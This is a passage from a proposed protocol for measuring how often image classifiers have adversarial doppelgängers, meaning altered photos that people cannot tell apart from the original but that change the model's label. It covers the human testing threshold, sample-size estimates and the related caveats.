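2. **Attack.** For each photograph, search for the least visible change that alters the label. Use several kinds of change, including noise, one-pixel shifts and fresh samples of texture. A few viewers then discard the obvious failures and choose the best candidate.
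3. **Threshold.** Show new viewers the original and the altered image in random order, then repeat one of them and ask which it was. Collect 60 answers per pair and accept the pair as indistinguishable if at most 38 are right.
4. **Reported rate.** Give the share of the 400 photographs that have an accepted pair, along with the viewing conditions.

The limit of 38 corresponds to a cut-off of 75% correct. A pair that people can tell apart 75% of the time would pass by luck about 3% of the time, while a pair they can only guess on would pass about 99% of the time. The viewers in the third step must be new, and they should judge only one candidate per photograph. If they judged ten candidates that people can tell from the photograph 75% of the time, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would rise to about 26%.

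The test would need 24,000 answers, a little more than twice as many as Reznik and colleagues collected. At seven seconds each, these would take viewers about 47 hours in total. If 120 of the 400 photographs had an accepted pair, the rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Apart from the few pairs that pass by luck, this would be a lower bound on the share of photographs with an adversarial doppelgänger, because a better search might find more.

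Averaging over viewers can hide individual differences. If six of 60 people always saw the change and the rest guessed, about 33 answers would be right and the pair would pass. Testers could check for this by giving some viewers many trials with the same pair. They should also report which labels changed, since labelling two pictures of a cat "tabby" and "Persian" usually matters less than labelling one of them "lorry".

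A second rate, measured without an attacker, would show how much the problem matters in everyday use. Testers could take successive frames from a burst of photographs, keep the pairs that viewers cannot tell apart, and count how often the classifier labels the two frames differently. This rate might be very low even for a classifier that fails on a third of photographs when an attacker searches for the worst case.
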